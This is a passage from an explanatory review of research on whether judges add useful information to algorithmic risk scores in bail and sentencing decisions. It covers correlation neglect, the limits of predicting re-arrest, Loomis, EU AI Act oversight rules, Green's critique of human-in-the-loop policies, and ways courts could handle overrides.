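A court may also want to know whether added information would ever change a decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each signal relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. R(S) is her average payoff with the score alone, and R(S, H) is her average payoff when she also has the human's judgement. The human adds a value of R(S, H) − R(S).

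Suppose that jail prevents re-arrest, and that jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who is re-arrested. With only the score, the ideal decision-maker releases all 100 of A's defendants, since each has a 40% risk, and makes 40 errors. With A's flags, she jails the 50 flagged defendants, whose risk is 56%, and releases the other 50. She then makes 34 errors (22 needless detentions and 12 re-arrests), so the flags prevent six errors per 100 defendants.

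Now suppose the court considers a needless detention twice as bad as a re-arrest. Jail then makes sense only when the risk of re-arrest is above two thirds. The flagged defendants are below that, so the ideal decision-maker releases everyone with or without A's help. A knows as much as before, but her knowledge has no value to this court. Two courts could therefore disagree about whether a judge adds anything even if they agree about what she knows.

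To estimate the value from data, we fit one model that predicts the outcome from the score alone and another that uses both the score and the human's judgement. We then compare the decisions each model would support, preferably on cases that weren't used to fit either one. Tan and colleagues did something similar with the Broward data, but measured AUC instead of a payoff.

The formula can also be reversed. R(S, H) − R(H) measures what the score adds to the judge's own decisions, and a court whose judges already decide without a score needs to know this difference. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more when helped by a model that had more of the information missing from their own decisions.

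These values are upper limits, because real people don't use information ideally. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake videos. The AI made good use of one clue, a flickering face, that people mostly missed. Showing people the AI's prediction closed only part of this gap.

### Knowing more and doing worse

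Good advice can also make people less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using it badly. An ideal user has no such loss, so advice can't make them less accurate. Anyone else does worse with advice whenever the loss exceeds the value of the new information.

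They focus on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two overlapping signals as independent. A judge makes this mistake if she reads a long criminal record and then takes a high risk score as confirmation, although the score is high because of the same record.

Suppose 30% of defendants are re-arrested, which is odds of 3 to 7. A long record triples the odds to 9 to 7, or a risk of 56%. The tool uses only the record, so it gives 56%. The judge has also read the affidavit, which contains a reassuring fact that lowers the odds by a third, to 6 to 7. Her estimate is therefore 46%, which is correct given everything she knows. Then she sees the score. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the record twice, tripling the odds again to 18 to 7, or 72%. Her estimate is now much further from the correct 46% than the tool's is.

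Amin and colleagues model a human and a tool that each draw cues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the tool's cues that the human already has. If it is below one half, advice always helps, even if the person ignores the correlation between her information and the tool's. Above one half, advice from a weak tool makes a person who ignores the correlation less accurate than she would be alone. For example, if the overlap is 70% and her own information is as precise as the base rate she starts from, the tool must be at least 80% as precise as she is for its advice to help. When the overlap is higher still (above 75% in this example), a person with advice is never more accurate than both the unaided human and the tool.

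Under this model, the PSA is unlikely to improve bail decisions much, because a judge who has the criminal record already has almost all the information the PSA uses. That fits the Dane County result, where the PSA had no clear effect on accuracy. It fits Green and Chen's laboratory results less well, because their participants also had all the facts the tool used, yet the score improved their forecasts.

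The cases probably give different answers because the model assumes people weigh their own cues correctly, and lay people don't. The score gave them no new facts, but they could learn from it how much the facts mattered and roughly how common violations were. Participants also seem to have counted some facts twice, as correlation neglect predicts, but the benefit of better weights was larger. An experienced judge may have less to learn about weights, and would then gain less from the score but could still double count. This is a conjecture, since the paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring overlap to future work.

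### What researchers have tested on re-arrest

None of these papers applies its method to re-arrest. The swap test uses data from hospital patients and students, and the indistinguishability method uses data from emergency patients, X-rays, and photographs of teams that had attempted an escape room. Guo and colleagues' examples include X-rays and fake videos. An earlier framework for an ideal decision-maker, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, used a re-arrest experiment, but it is mainly about how well people choose between their own answer and the tool's.

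The available data explain part of this gap. In the vignette experiments, the outcomes are known and the forecasts could not have affected them, which is ideal for the swap test. But if we match defendants on everything in the vignette, forecasters have no other information to distinguish them, so the test should find nothing except by chance. It could be informative only if we matched on the score or on a limited class of models. In courts, judges have private information, but many outcomes are missing.

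Some of the court studies come close to showing that judges know something beyond the record. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to have useful private information. The Utah judges' decisions predicted re-arrest among people who had the same recommendation, but not necessarily the same record. Rambachan's test for New York detects only mistakes that private information could not explain, so a judge who passes may still know nothing beyond the record.

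Another approach is to measure how often judges depart from what the record would suggest. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they found all the small decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. The decisions that every one of those trees got wrong made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

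The researchers read the hearing records and police statements for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned and the database lacked. The magistrates therefore did not seem to be acting at random, but their stated reasons may have nothing to do with risk, and the researchers did not check whether these decisions predicted re-arrest. The other decisions may follow simple rules less closely than they appear to. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would often be right.

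The magistrates' habits also differed. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. If judges differ mostly out of habit, much of their disagreement with a score will come from habit too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite similar evidence from an experiment with British bail decision-makers, in which a simple rule using two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. People who use two factors probably make little use of the details in an affidavit.

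Imai and colleagues explain that the judge's private information in Dane County, meaning what the judge knew beyond the PSA and its inputs, often came from an interview that a paralegal had already held with the arrested person. If a court recorded the answers in a standard form, a formula could also use them, and researchers could check whether they predict anything.

A proper test in court would require judges to write down a risk estimate before deciding. Researchers could then pair released defendants who had the same record and release conditions, and swap the estimates within each pair. Leaving out jailed defendants would weaken the test, because the defendants who worried the judge most would be missing. It would not by itself make a judge seem able to predict re-arrest when she can't. If neither her estimates nor her decisions carry any information about re-arrest, her estimates carry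 none among the people she releases.

### How much of re-arrest can anyone predict?

A person may also fail to add information because there is little left to know. Suppose half of defendants have a 20% chance of re-arrest and the other half have a 50% chance. Within each group, who is re-arrested depends on things nobody could know at the hearing, such as a quarrel next month or where police happen to patrol. A forecaster who knew each person's chance exactly would have an AUC of only about 0.66, which is in the range of the existing tools.

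Nobody knows how close real tools are to such a ceiling. The evidence suggests they are fairly close to the best predictions possible from age and criminal record alone. A formula using two facts nearly matched COMPAS, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods at this task. They suggest that crime data contain too few facts per person for complex models to find much that simple ones miss. But adding ten facts raised a model's AUC in Lin and colleagues' study, so other information can improve on predictions from age and record. No dataset contains everything a judge could learn at a hearing, so nobody knows how accurate predictions using all of it could be.

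Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that the limits are especially severe for rare violence. His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of future offenders that a tool flags divided by the share of other people that it flags. If the base rate is π, the flag is correct at least half the time only if

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π) / π.

Violent re-arrest before trial usually has a base rate of 2% to 5%. At 3%, the required ratio is about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, and calculates 4.3 for the COMPAS violence scale in Broward County. The Broward data use a broad definition of violence and a longer follow-up period, so the base rate there was 17.3%, and 47% of the people flagged were re-arrested for a violent offence. At a base rate of 3%, that would fall to about 12% of the people flagged.

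Recalibrating the score would not help, because it changes defendants' scores but not their ranking. Assuming that jailed defendants are more dangerous than released ones does not help much either. If the true base rate were 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16.

Pollanen says the bound applies to human judgement as much as to any model. This is correct as arithmetic, but the formula only gives the strength of evidence required. His estimates of how strong the evidence is come from tools that rely mainly on criminal history, so we can learn little from them about what an affidavit could add. A rare and telling fact can overcome the low base rate, but only for the few people it concerns. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 defendants would be re-arrested for violence, and that 10 of those 30 have made a specific threat to go back and hurt someone, as have 10 of the other 970. The threat has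 a likelihood ratio of 32, so a judge who flags the 20 people who made one is right half the time, but she misses 20 of the 30 who would be re-arrested for violence.

The judge could also build on the score. If a tool with a ratio of 4 flags someone, the risk rises from 3% to about 11%. To raise it to 50%, the judge's own information would need a ratio of about 8 among the people the tool has flagged. That ratio is higher than Pollanen's estimate for any current tool, and the information would have to come from facts the tool hasn't counted.

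Pollanen chose the 50% benchmark himself, and he says the law sets no such threshold. A flag that is right 12% of the time still identifies people with four times the average risk, which may justify supervision even if it doesn't justify jail. Re-arrest of any kind is also much more common. At Dane County's base rate of 30%, the ratio required to reach 50% is only about 2.3, so a judge with moderately useful private information has a realistic chance of moving a defendant's estimated risk across that threshold.

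## What the evidence means for keeping a human in the decision

A judge with useful private information will improve on a risk score only if she recognises what that information is worth and acts on it. Many policies take this for granted. Human review is becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States, according to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. As far as it concerns prediction, the argument for human review has three steps:

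1. The human knows relevant facts that the tool does not use.
2. The human can tell when those facts matter, and how much.
3. The human acts on that knowledge, so decisions improve overall.

### How well the steps hold up

There is good evidence that judges know facts the risk score leaves out, though how much they know depends on the court. The magistrates in Harris County and the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to have such information. The online experiments give no evidence either way, because their participants had almost no information beyond what the score used.

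The evidence that people can tell when a fact matters is much weaker. The workers in Lin and colleagues' study did almost no better when given ten additional relevant facts, and the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave weight to the wrong details. The main contrary evidence is that a minority of judges in that city chose well. Utah judges also sorted people by risk, but perhaps only by using the criminal record.

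Overrides improve decisions overall only if the good ones outweigh the bad. For most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the bad ones outweighed the good. The commissioners in Dane County did better, but perhaps only because the tool's cut-offs were harsh. Even a judge who predicts well may not act on her prediction if going against the tool could have bad consequences for her.

### Loomis and COMPAS at sentencing

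The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included his COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

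Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was a trade secret he could not check, because it described groups rather than him, and because it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

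But the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings, including that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population and that some studies raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

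These limits depend heavily on the judge. The court noted that corrections staff should override the score when other facts call for it, and said it expected judges to use their discretion too. It did not examine whether people who depart from the score predict better than the score does. The warnings give a judge reasons to be cautious, but they don't specify how far or in which direction to depart from a particular score.

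The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet, because a judge alarmed by the score can usually cite the criminal history behind it as a separate reason. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are poor at judging how a score affected their decisions. Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment greatly overestimated how often they had changed their yes-or-no answers.

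### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and allows a larger group of "high-risk" uses under certain conditions. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow and leaves other kinds of crime prediction legal.

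The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. Under that principle, people should be judged on what they have actually done. They should not be judged on profiling alone, without objective grounds for suspicion that a human has assessed. Human involvement therefore helps determine whether a use of prediction is legal.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, when the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they have little influence on decisions, but the European Commission notes in its examples that systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. A reoffending score would therefore probably count as high-risk even if a judge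 always made the final decision.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 14* as it stood in July 2026. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

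The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

It will be hard to tell whether a court complies with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when a person understands a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act makes developers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias but does too little about its causes in the system's design and the setting where people use it.

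People also make the opposite mistake to automation bias, which is to reject good advice. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, they did this more often than they accepted bad advice. An official who tries hard not to rely on the machine could reject good advice more often.

### Green's critique

Ben Green, who ran the online pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people seem unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

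Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then review and approve the plan. For a bail court, this could mean testing whether its judges' overrides reduce misconduct before relying on them as a safeguard.

Research in other fields also gives reason to doubt that people improve on an algorithm. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, revised November 2026) summarises two reviews. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that measured the performance of people, algorithms, and people with algorithmic help. People with help did best in only 16. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone,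 with the losses concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But a combination can do worse than the algorithm and still do better than a person alone, which is the relevant comparison for a court that would otherwise have no score. In a newer experiment on hiring, McLaughlin and Spiess found a form of advice that let people outperform both the algorithm and unaided people.

Green's critique is strongest as a point about the burden of proof. The evidence shows that a court can't assume its judges will provide useful oversight, though they may be capable of it, since most of the experiments gave people nothing they could use to correct the tool.

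### When the score is wrong

The strongest reply to Green is a study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined how workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the children will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call. The tool flags the highest-risk calls for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss one.

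A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. The difference was larger when the score was too low. The table shows calls where workers saw a score between 11 and 15.

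| Score the workers saw | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers also investigated the calls that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

This is good evidence that experienced staff don't follow a score blindly. It is less clear how well they caught false alarms. They still investigated more than half of the mistakenly flagged calls, compared with about 45% of all calls, though many of the flagged calls may have deserved investigation anyway. Some of the recalculated scores may also include facts that emerged after the call, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault itself.

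Catching a faulty score is easier than improving a sound one. The workers had heard the call and could see the correct records in another part of the system, so they had facts that were missing from the tool's data. The 21-year-old in the PSA example has a pending charge, which accounts for three of his six points. If the database leaves out that charge, his score drops from 4 to 3. A judge who sees the charge in the file can notice the omission and correct the mistake, even if she predicts re-arrest no better than the PSA does.

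When a charge is missing from the tool's inputs, a judge who knows about it adds information to the faulty score. She may add nothing to the correct score, which already includes the charge. An automatic check of the inputs could make the same correction. To improve on the correct score, she would have to know something about the defendant that the tool never uses and give it the right weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that people can usually tell when software has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which defendants will come back to court. The study therefore supports giving judges the records behind a score and the power to reject it. The workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and staff who have always had a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

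### Reasons that do not depend on prediction

Even if judges predict no better than a tool, accountability is one reason to want a judge to decide. A defendant can ask a judge for her reasons and appeal her decision, and in some places voters can remove her. These checks provide accountability only if the judge is actually responsible for the decision. Green warns that if she approves whatever the tool recommends, her signature may only make it harder to hold the agency or the developer responsible.

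Another reason to keep a human in the decision is the right to be heard. In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin discussed *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case about a death sentence that rested partly on a confidential report. The leading opinion in *Gardner* held that the defendant had not received due process because he had no chance to deny or explain the information. A hearing can give defendants that chance even if it doesn't make predictions more accurate, but only if the person deciding listens and can change the outcome. When a judge makes the first decision from a file alone, as in the four Utah counties, the defendant doesn't have that chance at that stage.

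Judges may also have aims besides reducing risk. A longer sentence, for example, might prevent crime but be more than the person deserves. The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public as purposes of sentencing, and called a risk tool a "poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be.

Virginia is an example of how much such aims can matter. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.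 The score influenced judges, but they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

Judges departed from the tool most systematically for young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12%. If judges had followed the tool completely, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

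The score changed who went to jail or prison but not how many people did, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. In the 2019 working paper, judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find them very helpful. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

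Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research, including research on bail decisions, may have mistaken judges' deliberate leniency toward young people for prediction errors. But they infer the judges' aims from a pattern of leniency, and some judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend.

This objection does not account for the results from the mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, and most did worse than the algorithm even within age groups.

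### Advice can change what a decision costs

A recommendation may influence a judge even if it gives her no new information about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this in Kentucky. Judges there made bail decisions by telephone and could already hear whether a defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the scores unchanged but made release without money bail the recommended decision for everyone with a low or moderate score.

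About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but before the change judges set such lenient terms in only 32% of cases. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% after the change. Some of that rise could be due to the scores, because the law also required judges to consider them, but Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they were not, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

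She found that lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had none of the tool's risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a score to know that such people are low risk.

These effects look much larger than the small, temporary rise in Kentucky's overall release rate that Green and Chen cite. One possible reason is that, under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Taking those cases out of the bail system could have lowered the overall release rate and hidden part of the effect, whereas Albright left them out of her sample.

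Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the state's advice. But the data do not show what judges were thinking, and some may have become more lenient because they respected the legislature's wishes.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same idea mathematically. Suppose jailing someone needlessly is a loss to society of 1, and releasing someone who then commits misconduct is a loss of 2. If *p* is the chance of misconduct, jail has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and release has an expected loss of 2*p*. The judge should therefore release anyone whose risk is below one third.

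Now suppose the tool recommends jail, and the judge expects trouble, which she counts as an additional loss of 2, if she releases the person and he commits misconduct. Her expected loss from release is then 4*p*, so she will release him only if his risk is below one fifth. If the affidavit has correctly convinced her that his risk is 25%, she will jail him anyway. She understood her private information but didn't act on it, because releasing him against the recommendation could bring her more trouble.

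A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If judges already fear being blamed for releasing people, they may use the stricter cut-off of one fifth before they receive any advice. Official advice to release could remove that fear and move them back to one third. Following the recommendation more often would then improve decisions, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants.

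Other evidence suggests that concern about blame affects judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. In Virginia, a second score allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, yet sex offenders' sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for being lenient.

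This complicates the argument from accountability. Advice that protects a judge from unfair blame also makes her less answerable for the decision.

### Options for courts

The simplest arrangement is free override, in which judges can ignore the tool whenever they like. This lets them use private information and consider aims other than risk. But when judges had this freedom in the mid-Atlantic city, only about 10% of them predicted re-arrest better than the algorithm. Free override also makes a policy hard to carry out. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

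A court could instead require judges to give reasons for an override. The effect depends largely on how strict the rule is. In Kentucky, a judge only had to give the officer a few words by telephone, such as "flight risk". Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval, and its workers still dismissed about a third of the flagged calls. Neither case shows whether requiring reasons makes overrides more accurate, and Green considers written reasons untested. The model by McLaughlin and Spiess also suggests that a rule that makes every override more troublesome will discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

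The best argument for recording judges' reasons for overriding the score may be that a court could learn which reasons predict re-arrest. It could check whether people released for a given reason were later re-arrested, and whether those jailed for a given reason resemble released defendants who were not re-arrested. It could then drop reasons that predict nothing, such as a missing telephone number, from its list of accepted reasons, and might keep others, such as a specific threat against a victim. A separate category for overrides unrelated to risk, such as leniency for a young defendant, would keep researchers from counting them as failed predictions.

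Courts would struggle to identify judges with enough proven skill to be given more discretion. The 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city heard about 610 cases each and released roughly 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error for one judge's rate is about 1.6 percentage points, while the average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases. Giving some judges more discretion would also mean that defendants faced different rules depending on who was on duty, and a judge who predicts well might not be better at weighing blame or listening to people.

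The last option is to withhold advice in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a tool should give no advice when its prediction is uncertain, because a borderline score contains little information but can still discourage a judge from using her own. In a hiring experiment, they asked people to make 25 decisions and randomly varied the kind of advice people received. The version that outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain.

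This is the most encouraging result for complementarity among the four options, but it comes from hypothetical hiring decisions. In Dane County, the expected gain from choosing when to show the PSA was small. Judges may also learn that a case is borderline when they get no advice. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, but Albright's study can't show how this affected judges because it used those defendants as the comparison group.

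A court could compare rules for overriding a score by running a randomised trial like those in Dane County and Utah. For example, judges might be free to override the score in even-numbered cases but have to give a reason from a fixed list in odd-numbered ones. A judge would make the decision in both groups, and the court would learn whether requiring a reason improved decisions.
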